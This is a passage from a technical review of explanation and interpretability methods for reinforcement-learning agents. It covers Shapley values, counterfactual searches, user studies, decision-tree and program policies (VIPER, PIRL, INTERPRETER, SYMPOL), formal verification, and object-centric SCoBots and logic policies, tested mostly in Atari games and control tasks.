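*Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "interventional robustness" for a training procedure's resistance to such accidents. To measure it, the researchers trained several agents in the same way, altered the state of a game and compared the agents' actions. If nine out of ten agents go up when they face the same altered screen, the procedure is fairly robust at that point, whereas a five–five split means that chance decided what the agents learned there. The researchers tested eight algorithms in three Atari games. Interventional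 robustness varied with the algorithm and the amount of training, and a high game score did not guarantee it.

Avery and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations need this property. It matters most when an explanation is meant to apply to a method or to a later version of the same agent. A developer who fixes a problem and retrains the agent can't assume that the earlier counterfactuals still hold. The property matters less to someone who works with a single agent that never changes, because a true counterfactual remains true of that agent even if other agents trained the same way behave differently.

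### Dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds to every possible team. Here the players are the features of a state. The payoff can be the agent's behaviour (the probability of the action it chose) or its value estimate (the return it predicts). These two choices can give different explanations. Once an unreturnable shot is on its way in Pong, the ball's position still affects the predicted return, but the paddle's next move can't change the outcome. Saulières lists SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, among the methods researchers adopted from work on classifiers.

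With two features, the height b of the ball and the height e of the opponent's paddle, the ball's share is

φ(b) = ½ [v(b) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(b, e) − v(e)]

where v is the payoff when the agent has only the listed features, and ∅ means that it has neither. Take a network that follows the opponent and ignores the ball. In the state to be explained both objects are high on the screen, and the network goes up with probability 1. It also does so when it has only e, so v(e) = 1. With no information it goes up half the time, so v(∅) = 0.5.

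The value of v(b) depends on how the analyst fills in the missing opponent. The analyst can draw e at random from all of play, regardless of the ball. Then v(b) = 0.5, the ball's share is 0 and the opponent's is 0.5, which matches how the network works. Alternatively, the analyst can draw an e that normally occurs with this b. Since the opponent tracks the ball, e will also be high, v(b) will be close to 1, and each object will get a share of 0.25. This wrongly gives half the credit to the ball, which the network never uses. The first convention avoids that mistake, but it gives the network combinations of ball and paddle that rarely occurred in training, so the network's outputs for them may be erratic.

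The full calculation also takes a lot of computation. It uses every combination of features, which is more than a million for 20 features, so tools such as SHAP approximate it.

### Splitting the return into future rewards

A DQN agent predicts the return for each action as a single number. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of about 0.9 could mean one point ten steps from now or two points eighty steps from now. Anyone asking why the agent prefers an action will want to know the size and timing of the reward it expects.

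Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis, splits the number up. An expected sum equals the sum of the expectations, so

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

and a network can learn to output the separate terms for the next N steps. Comparing the terms for two actions then shows when the agent expects one to pay off more than the other. For people without a technical background, a language model turns the list of expected rewards into a short text.

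An ordinary agent does not output these terms, so Towers retrains it, using the original agent as the teacher, and measures how closely the two agree. Strictly speaking, the explanation then describes the retrained network. It also reports the agent's predictions, which can be wrong. For example, a Pong agent facing an opponent that has stopped moving might keep predicting points that are never scored.

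Towers also developed explanation methods that don't change the trained agent. They search a record of the agent's past play for similar decisions and show the user a video of what happened next.

### STACHE: explaining by the limits of a decision

Saliency maps and Shapley values assign a number to each part of a state. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) object in *STACHE* that such numbers don't give people a concrete alternative. *STACHE* explains a decision by listing the robustness region, which is all the connected variations of a state in which the agent would still do the same thing, and the smallest changes that would make it do something else.

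The method needs a state made up of separate factors. In Taxi, a standard test game, a taxi collects a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drops them off. Its state's factors are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the number of squares between the taxi positions, plus one if the passenger's location differs and plus another one if the destination differs. States at distance 1 are neighbours.

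The search starts from the state to be explained and checks which action the policy takes in each neighbouring state. If the action is the same, the search adds the state to the region and continues to its neighbours. If the action differs, the search lists the state as a counterfactual and goes no further from that state. Because the search works outwards one layer at a time, it can't miss a closer counterfactual. On a shortest path to the nearest counterfactual, every state before it must share the original action, since otherwise that state would be a nearer counterfactual.

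The result is exact because the program queries the policy itself rather than an approximation, such as a distilled tree. The method doesn't need the network's weights, but it assumes that the policy is deterministic.

Elashkin and Grumberg followed a DQN agent through training. In one state, the taxi is next to the passenger and should pick them up. The untrained agent drove into a wall instead, and its region held nine apparently unrelated states. After training, the agent picked up the passenger, and its region held three states that differed only in the destination. This makes sense because the destination doesn't affect whether to pick someone up. In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent chose the wrong direction, and its region contained only that state. The fully trained agent's region contained 125 of the game's 500 states.

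A large region is therefore not always a good sign, since some actions, such as picking up a passenger, should depend on more exact conditions than driving south does. In MiniGrid, a simple navigation game, Elashkin and Grumberg called a PPO agent's decision to move forward brittle because its region had only two states. They could tell that this small region was a flaw, unlike that of a pickup, only because they knew what the task required.

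The method is limited to discrete settings because it relies on a smallest possible change. If the taxi's position could be any real number, there would be no nearest neighbour to try first, and a region could contain infinitely many states. Rounding positions to a grid would solve this, but the guarantee would then cover only the grid points. Images are discrete, but they have far too many neighbours. A greyscale screen of 84 by 84 pixels has about 14,000 variations at distance 1 and roughly 100 million at distance 2. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops after the first layer containing a counterfactual, but on a raw screen that counterfactual would probably be a few altered pixels that mean nothing to a person. Splitting the state into different factors also changes the distances and the region.

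### Do people understand the agent better?

In the hint-pixel experiment, Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the hints. The share of students who correctly picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% without saliency maps to 58.1% with them. That is a clear improvement, but the maps marked conspicuous dots that were not part of the game. Every student also saw the videos without maps first, so some of the gain may have come from watching twice.

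Counterfactual images have also helped people to spot a faulty agent. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people without machine-learning expertise described a normal and a flawed Space Invaders agent before and after seeing 20 explanations. They identified the flawed agent more effectively with counterfactual images than with similar real frames or no explanation. People's predictions of an agent's behaviour have also improved in some comparisons. *RACCER* (2023), which presents an earlier method by Gajcin and Dusparic, reports that users of that method predicted better than users of GANterfactual-RL, who were right 70.94% of the time.

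The ACTER study is less encouraging. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people and trained them on ten crashes with explanations, then showed them nine new crashes without any. Half had seen full counterfactual sequences. The others had only learned which action to change, without the alternative. The results were almost the same:

| | Counterfactual sequences | Action to change only |
|---|---|---|
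| Found the action responsible | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Found a way to prevent the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Yet the people who had seen the sequences rated them as more useful and detailed, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence "a worrying discovery". This result shows why satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether people understand the agent. The study can't show whether either kind of explanation helped, because every group received explanations.

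Towers tested understanding with a task modelled on debugging. In a survey, 100 people had to work out an unknown Ms Pac-Man agent's goal from an explanation of its decisions, with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. Explanations based on the future were significantly more effective than the alternatives, and people preferred them. But the task suits the method, because if an agent has learned to collect one kind of reward, a forecast of the rewards it expects comes close to stating its goal. Finding an unknown fault is harder because the user has no list of faults to choose from.

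The better results come from tasks where the explanation shows people the answer, as with dots at the top of the screen or a forecast that names the reward. The motorway task required people to apply what they had learned from one chain of events to another, and the explanations hardly differed in their results. Most of these participants were not experts, and most of the researchers were evaluating their own methods. Engineers who debug agents for a living may benefit more from the explanations.

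### When two cues move together

In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle stay at nearly the same height, so an explanation fitted only to recordings of such play can't show which of the two a policy follows.

Changing one cue at a time works better. If the agent's action changes when only the opponent's paddle moves, its choice in that state depends on that paddle. A search like STACHE's could run this test across a whole neighbourhood of states, using positions instead of pixels as factors. The results would hold for the policy only in the states searched, and the agent may be reacting partly because those states are unfamiliar.

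Seeing no change in an agent's action when a cue is hidden is weaker evidence than seeing one, because the agent may still use the cue. For example, a network might move up if either the ball or the opponent is high on the screen. When both are high, hiding only one of them doesn't change the action, because the other is enough to trigger it. Testing one cue at a time would suggest that neither matters. Shapley values would credit both, because they include the case in which both are hidden.

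An agent's reaction to a blurred cue can also mislead researchers about how it uses that cue. For example, an agent may react to a blurred ball because it uses the ball to tell whether a rally is in progress, while using the other paddle to decide where to aim. To find out whether the agent uses the ball to detect a rally or to aim, researchers need to move the ball as well as hide it.

Realistic counterfactual images may make the problem worse. Ordinary Pong frames almost never show the ball and the opponent far apart, so a generator trained on them will tend to lower both when it produces a realistic screen on which the agent moves down.

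## Policies written as decision trees and programs

When a decision tree or short program chooses an agent's actions, people can read it to see which inputs the agent uses, even if two cues always appear together in ordinary play. But such policies are hard to train. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each of which changes its output slightly. A tree consists of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball higher than 50?", and a small change to a test usually either changes nothing or switches the action for a whole group of states. Many researchers therefore train a network first and then translate it into a tree or program.

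### From a network to a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a translation method called VIPER. The network serves as a teacher, and a tree learns to imitate it over several rounds:

1. The current tree plays several episodes. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
2. VIPER records which action the network would take in each state that came up, and adds these pairs to a growing collection.
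3. VIPER gives each state a weight and draws a training set from the collection, picking heavier states more often.
4. CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, fits a new tree to this training set.

After the last round, VIPER compares all the trees and keeps the one that plays best.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the network never reaches. A Pong network that always stays close to the ball gives no examples of how to recover from the far corner. An older method, DAGGER, already worked this way. VIPER adds the weight

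w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the return the network can expect after action a, V(s) is the value of the network's own choice, and the minimum is the value of the worst action. If a state's two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1, and a wrong move hardly matters. If they are worth 10 and −5, the weight is 15, so this state counts 150 times as much. States like this, where the choice of action strongly affects the return, are critical states.

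Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show why agreement with the teacher is a poor goal by itself. The agent starts in the middle, with the largest reward to the left and a slightly smaller one at the right-hand end. To collect the largest reward, it must step down at one particular spot. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every state on its path except that one but earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. Counting disagreements therefore favours the first policy, whereas weighting each disagreement by how much reward it loses favours the second.

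VIPER's weight for a state is only a rough measure of how much reward a mistake there would lose. With action values of 10, 9.9 and −5, the weight is 15, the gap between the best and worst values, even if the tree only ever confuses the two good actions. For networks that output probabilities instead of action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability. The weight then depends on how strongly the network favours one action, which may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose.

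In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree that won every point, as its DQN teacher did. The teacher worked from pixels, but the tree received only a short list of numbers describing the ball and the agent's own paddle, so it could not have learned to follow the opponent's paddle. The tree had 769 nodes (384 tests and 385 actions), while DAGGER needed 7,967 for the same score. A person can trace any single decision through the 769-node tree but will struggle to predict its overall play. *SPOT* (2025) considers a tree simple enough to simulate by hand only if its depth or number of leaves is limited.

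Later experiments cast doubt on how much the weighting helps. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes did about equally well in Atari Pong. They suggest that the contradiction may come from their different kind of test or their way of limiting tree size. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) tuned VIPER separately for four tasks, and the best settings used the weights in two. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not reach the best available balance between size and performance, so they can also be larger than necessary.

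### Searching for a program

A program can do things that a plain tree can't, such as add up recent sensor readings. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, known as PIRL, defined a small programming language for policies and tested it in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The designer also supplies a sketch, which restricts the shape of the programs. For TORCS, the sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering device that steers a quantity towards a target:

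action = c₁ × (current error) + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (latest change)

The error is the target minus the sensor reading. The search has to find the conditions, the sensors and the constants.

Searching directly for programs with a high return works badly because a small edit can turn a program that drives well into one that crashes. PIRL therefore trains a neural network first and then searches for a program that imitates it. The search generates programs similar in structure to the current one, shorter ones first, and tunes their constants. It compares their actions with the network's on a set of driving situations and keeps the program that matches most closely. It then drives a lap with that program and adds the situations from the lap to the set. The search stops when the return no longer improves.

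Verma and colleagues showed that these parts were necessary by removing them. Without the sketch, or without the new situations from each lap, the search ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could finish a lap. Without the network, it found one for the easier of two training tracks, but that program took more than two minutes per lap, compared with about one minute for the full method.

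One resulting program controls the accelerator using two of the 29 available sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The programs drove more slowly than the network on the training tracks, but they finished on four unseen tracks where the network crashed every time.

The programs were also more robust to faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors at random, choosing these two because the programs depended on them. With a 50% chance of blocking, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres, even though the test should have favoured the network, which had 27 other sensors. But part of the gap may come from speed, since a slower car has more time to recover from a bad reading.

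### Programs that a person can edit

Kohler and colleagues developed INTERPRETER, which distils a network into a tree and prints the tree as Python code. Its main change from VIPER is that the tree can also test the difference between two inputs. This lets it express "the ball is above the paddle" in one line, whereas an ordinary tree, which compares one input with a fixed number, needs many tests to approximate it. The Atari agents receive lists of object positions rather than pixels, and the method discards positions that never change.

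INTERPRETER's 64-node programs matched or beat their neural teachers in six of eight Atari games, but no program of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher in Tennis. INTERPRETER also failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, two simulated walking robots. In the ablations, trees without the two-input tests performed much worse.

Code has the advantage that a person can correct it without retraining the agent. In the submarine game Seaquest, the player's task according to the manual is to rescue divers, but the rewards come from shooting enemies. The INTERPRETER program brought a diver to the surface in only 18.6% of cases. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up depending on a diver's position, and the figure rose to 98.5%. In one of the Pong program's six tests, they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height. The program kept its score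 in the normal game and no longer failed when the opponent stood still.

Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy above those of three other methods for explainability, interpretability and trust. These ratings are opinions and may not reflect understanding, since users in the ACTER study showed false confidence.

Another INTERPRETER example shows that readable code can accurately describe how a program decides yet mislead readers about how the expert it imitates decided. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator, which applies set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose exactly the same actions, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from a quantity of nitrogen. Such a test is easy to understand when it subtracts one screen position from another, but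 here it compares days with nitrogen.

### Training the tree itself

Another drawback of distillation is that training improves one policy and the agent then uses a different one. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured how much the return fell when a tree replaced the trained model. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, where anything over 0.8 counts as large. The drop was 2.5 to 3.4 for distilled trees. A second common approach is to train a soft tree, in which every test gives a degree of "yes", and round the answers afterwards. The drop for that approach was 3.1.

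Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary tree directly with PPO, and its d was −0.02. The obstacle is that a yes-or-no test has no slope, so gradient-based training can't tell which way to move the threshold. SYMPOL uses the hard answer when the tree acts but computes the adjustment as if the test were the smooth curve

S(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is the input minus the threshold. If the ball is at 52 and the threshold at 50, the tree answers "yes", and training uses the slope of S at z = 2, about 0.10. At z = 20 the slope is practically zero, so a threshold mainly responds to states close to it. The method chooses which input to test in a similar way.

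Training a tree this way is less stable than training a neural network because a change near the top of the tree sends many states down different branches. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, eventually 128 times as much as at the start. It also uses a full neural network to estimate returns during training, but only the tree chooses actions.

A small d means that people read the same policy that was trained, but that policy can still perform poorly. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing up a pole and balance it, SYMPOL scored −323, the distilled trees −854 or worse, and an ordinary network −191. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, SYMPOL beat the distilled trees but scored −57 against the network's 241. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes.

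Marton and colleagues also used a SYMPOL tree to find a case of goal misgeneralisation. In DistShift, a MiniGrid task, the agent has to walk around lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. SYMPOL solved it reliably, but the tree showed that the agent kept an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. No part of the rule concerned finding the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as neural agents did. After they trained it with random positions, the new tree included a test for the goal and solved the altered levels. DistShift's designers built it to expose this kind of failure, though, so the experimenters already had a good idea what to look for.

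### Proving that a policy is safe

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly so that a computer could formally verify them. Formal verification proves a statement about every state in a given range, including states that never come up in test games.

The simplest such statement is about how far the input can change before the action does. Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box-shaped region of states, so a computer can calculate the distance from any state to the nearest box with a different action. If a tree moves the paddle up whenever the ball's height is above 50, and the ball is at 53, the height can fall by 3 before the action changes. STACHE needed discrete states to search for the limits of a decision, but this calculation also works when positions can take any value, because a tree has a finite number of boxes.

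In Atari Pong, this calculation took just under three seconds for each of five states. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, on a network with the same inputs. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and gave no answer for the fifth within an hour.

A more useful property to prove is that the agent never loses. The proof requires the game's exact dynamics, which were unavailable for Atari Pong, so Bastani and colleagues built a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. If that holds for every starting position and speed, the same argument applies after each return, so the ball never gets past the paddle.

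VIPER's 31-node tree had a perfect score in this game, but the solver found a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball. Bastani and colleagues traced the miss to one region where the tree chose a bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer one. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the problem. The original network did not make this mistake, so converting it into a tree had introduced a fault that the score did not reveal. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults.

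| Property checked | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small input changes leave the action the same | Atari Pong, 769 nodes | Holds up to a change of between 0.5 and 2.8, depending on the state |
| The ball never gets past the paddle | Toy Pong, 31 nodes | False at first, proved after the repair |
| The pole on a moving cart stays up | Cart-pole | Proved for ten steps, with simplified physics |
| The pole returns to balance | Cart-pole, 3 nodes | Proved if every measurement starts within 0.03 of balance, with approximate physics |

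The original tree and network both scored perfectly at keeping the pole up, but neither was stable in the strict sense of settling at the balance point. For the last proof, Bastani and colleagues therefore had to distil a classical controller instead. The resulting three-node tree has a formula at each leaf rather than a fixed action.

The cart-pole entries also show how much a proof depends on the physics model. A proof about simplified physics does not cover a change in dynamics such as a sticky wheel on a real cart. The Pong result covers only observation errors, and only around five states.

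In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) proved that verifying the safety of these policies is undecidable in general, even for very simple dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. If the proof only has to cover a fixed period, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient algorithm is known for such problems. Real systems also keep moving between decisions. In the paper's cart-pole example, a tree with two tests acts every 0.02 seconds, and a proof that covers only those moments gives a weaker guarantee than one that also covers the motion between them.

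*In Search of Trees* (2024) presents a search algorithm that finds the best tree of a given form, or proves that no adequate one exists, without needing the equations of the system. The experiments covered cart-pole, pendulum and MountainCar (where an underpowered car has to climb a hill), each with two actions. The expected running time grows exponentially with the number of tests in the tree.

A computer can verify a policy that is hard for a person to read. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* checks such policies, each made of many trees, by adapting a method first developed for neural networks. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a soft tree that behaves identically, and tests whether the conversion makes verification easier. Network verification has also advanced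 since Reluplex. In *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) describe a scalable method for networks that control physical systems. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of running times is therefore a poor guide to how trees and networks compare today.

### Do programs generalise better?

Several results, including PIRL's success on unseen race tracks, suggest that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four papers that support this claim. They suspected that the networks had failed for reasons such as receiving too many inputs or learning to drive too fast, rather than because they were networks.

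The original reward in TORCS was

r = v × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

with β = 1, where v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. Driving faster pays as long as the bracket is positive. On the centre line that means any angle below 45 degrees. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, which lowers the limit to about 27 degrees and so makes speed pay less often. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The brackets show how many of the cautious networks that had learned the training track also finished the new one.

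| Track | PIRL program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training track | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

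After training on Aalborg, the cautious networks drove faster than the program and still finished both new tracks, which is strong evidence that a network can transfer. After training on the easier track, the program was faster and more dependable. The cautious reward also made training unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier track, and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, whereas the program finished the new tracks in all three of its runs. A developer can discard failed networks before using them, but must train them first. The re-examination did not repeat PIRL's test with blocked sensors.

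Karel is a grid world in which an agent moves around and picks up or puts down markers. LEAPS, the method from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, searches for programs that solve Karel tasks. These programs can check only a few things nearby, such as whether the square in front is clear. The neural network in the earlier comparison received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, fully connected network the same local checks as the programs, plus its own last action, which matters because going up and going down a staircase can look the same from one square. Both methods trained on grids of at most 12 by 12 squares and were then tested on grids of 100 by 100. The table shows average return on the small and large grids, where 1 is a complete solution.

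| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, local checks and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

The simpler network matched or beat the programs on both grid sizes, although no method worked in the large Harvester. Local checks favour rules such as "follow the wall on the right", which work in a maze of any size. Local checks alone were not enough, since an earlier network with local checks and a more complex memory scored 1.00 in the small maze and 0.04 in the large one.

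The third task, leaving a parking space, gave a mixed result. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. State-machine programs produced by a 2020 method from Inala and colleagues succeeded on average in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, while the average success rate of DQN networks fell from 86% to 18%. However, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

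Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to outperform networks on tasks that need an organised memory, such as a queue of places to visit. Their example is a maze with few walls to follow. A language model wrote a program that solved every test maze, while networks scored about 0.1. But the program had access to the complete map and the goal's position, whereas the agent in the problem they describe can sense only nearby squares. They had criticised the earlier papers for this kind of unequal comparison. The program used breadth-first search, a textbook method that was very probably in the language model's training data, and the result comes from a single run.

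The TORCS and Karel results suggest that a policy generalises when it depends on few inputs and has not adapted too closely to the training conditions. A programming language encourages both, but the results don't show that a policy generalises because it is a program. A network can have the same advantages if someone arranges them. In Karel, this meant giving the network the local checks that the language's designers had already chosen. In TORCS, the program search reduced the accelerator's inputs from 29 sensors to two without anyone specifying which to drop, although it also relied on a sketch from people who knew how engineers control cars.

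## Agents that reason over objects and named concepts

In the Karel and TORCS experiments, the information a policy received mattered at least as much as whether the policy was a program or a network. Object-centric policies receive a list of objects and properties, such as "ball, x = 80, y = 92", instead of thousands of pixel colours. A person can read such a list, and it leaves out most of the visual detail that can mislead a network. Many researchers therefore expect object-centric agents to be easier to explain and more robust. The Pong results are a reason for caution, because the SCoBots that followed the opponent's paddle also received a list of objects.

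### From the screen to an action

SCoBots, or Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, build on an idea from image classification. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One turns an image x into named quantities c, such as the colour of an object, and the other predicts the label y from c alone:

x → c → y

All the information passes through c, so a person can check which concepts the model uses and correct them. Delfosse and colleagues added a second bottleneck for relations between objects, because the right move in a game usually depends on their relative positions.

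The table follows one Pong decision through a SCoBot. The numbers are invented, and heights are in pixels from the top of the screen.

| Stage | How it works | Pong example |
|---|---|---|
| Object extraction | A detector lists each object with its position, previous position, size and colour | Agent's paddle at 120, opponent's paddle at 90, ball at 92 |
| Relations | Fixed functions compute distances, speeds and similar quantities | The opponent's paddle is 30 pixels above the agent's, and the ball is 28 pixels above it |
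| Action | A decision tree compares these quantities with thresholds | The gap between the paddles is more than 10 pixels, so the agent moves up |

PPO first trains a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to choose actions from the relations. VIPER then distils this network into the tree. The detector and the relational functions stay fixed throughout. A person chooses the functions in advance, and they include the distance along each axis, speed, velocity and the point where one object will cross another's path.

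The bottleneck makes a shortcut visible but doesn't prevent it. In the example, the gap between the paddles is a named quantity like any other, and the tree uses it.

### Repairing an agent through its concepts

An expert who finds a problem in the tree can remove the concept behind it and retrain the agent. Delfosse and colleagues call this pruning. The expert can prune objects, properties, relational functions, a function for just one pair of objects, or actions that do nothing in the game. Delfosse and colleagues repaired the Pong agents by pruning the opponent.

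Pruning only the vertical distance between the paddles would be a smaller change, but it might not work, because a network that still receives both paddles' positions can compute the distance itself. Removing the opponent altogether is safer, but it takes away information that a good player would use to aim.

Another repair adds a reward based on the concepts. A Pong agent that moves at random takes 2,230 steps on average to win a point. With an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, a beginning agent made a winning shot about every 820 steps. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent.

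Kangaroo needed a different reward because punching monkeys earned more points than rescuing the joey. Delfosse and colleagues say their extra reward is based on the distance between mother and joey, but their code rewards the agent for moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards throughout, which amounts to showing it the route. SCoBots trained with this reward completed the level, while the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots did not. The comparison is uneven because the pixel agents trained without the extra reward. They could have used it too, although calculating it would still have required the object positions.

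Rewards written in terms of concepts can also go wrong. In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for being close to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed, and the agent skied properly.

### How well SCoBots play

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and pixel agents on nine Atari games, with 20 million frames and three training runs per game. The table shows average scores. "Guided" agents had pruned concepts and, in some games, extra rewards.

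| Game | Guided SCoBots | Unguided SCoBots | Pixel agents | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137 | 107 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 69 | 97 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
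| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The paper concludes that SCoBots did at least as well as pixel agents in all nine games and slightly better in five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. In Boxing, this is true only of the unguided agents. The paper also reports that guided SCoBots reached human scores in Skiing, but their average in the table is about 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

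The pixel agents are a weak benchmark in some games. Delfosse and colleagues used a recent version of the Atari games, in which the console repeats the agent's last action a quarter of the time. On an older version, their own pixel agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, far above the SCoBots' scores on the newer one. The two set-ups differ in several ways, and SCoBots were not tested on the older version in these results. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that an agent can pass all its information through readable concepts and still learn these games about as well as a pixel agent with the same short training.

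### Perfect objects and an expert

The SCoBots got their objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads them almost perfectly from the console's memory, so they did not have to find them in the image. To simulate a worse detector, Delfosse and colleagues removed objects from OCAtari's output 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as those trained without it in every game except Kangaroo.

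The test covered only agents that used a neural network to choose actions. A decision tree may be more sensitive to position errors because a small error can push a value across a threshold. The agents also trained with the noise, so the test doesn't show what happens when a detector gets worse after training. Delfosse and colleagues report that detectors trained without labels can replace OCAtari when the agent plays, but that performance drops.

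Trees rely on relational functions much more than networks do. When the experimenters removed these functions, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the networks did clearly worse only in Seaquest. A network can calculate the distance between two objects from their positions, but an ordinary tree can't do so directly, so Kohler and colleagues let their trees compare two inputs.

A list of objects can also leave out something important. In Ms Pac-Man, the player has to navigate a maze, but a list of ghosts and pellets doesn't describe the walls. Someone has to notice the omission and add a suitable concept.

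The repairs likewise depend on an expert who knows the task well enough to recognise a bad concept. This is easy in Pong, where the player should obviously follow the ball. A power-grid expert may be unable to tell whether a surprising relation in the tree is a shortcut or a useful discovery.

### Policies made of weighted rules

A logic policy states the conditions for an action as a rule. In Getout, a game in which the agent needs a key, one rule is "go right if you do not have the key and the key is on your right". This rule works wherever the key is, whereas a decision tree that tests absolute positions needs separate branches for different places.

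Rules like this are hard to learn because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, developed a method called NUDGE that uses a trained neural network to narrow the search. It starts with simple rules and extends them one condition at a time. It scores each new rule R by how closely its choices match the network's:

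score(R) = (1/N) × Σ π_network(s) · π_R(s)

The sum runs over a set of states s. For each action, the dot multiplies the network's probability by the rule's probability, then adds the results. N is a correction that stops very simple rules from scoring too high. Suppose that in one state the network goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. A rule that goes right with probability 0.8 contributes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for that state, while one that goes left with probability 0.8 contributes 0.26.

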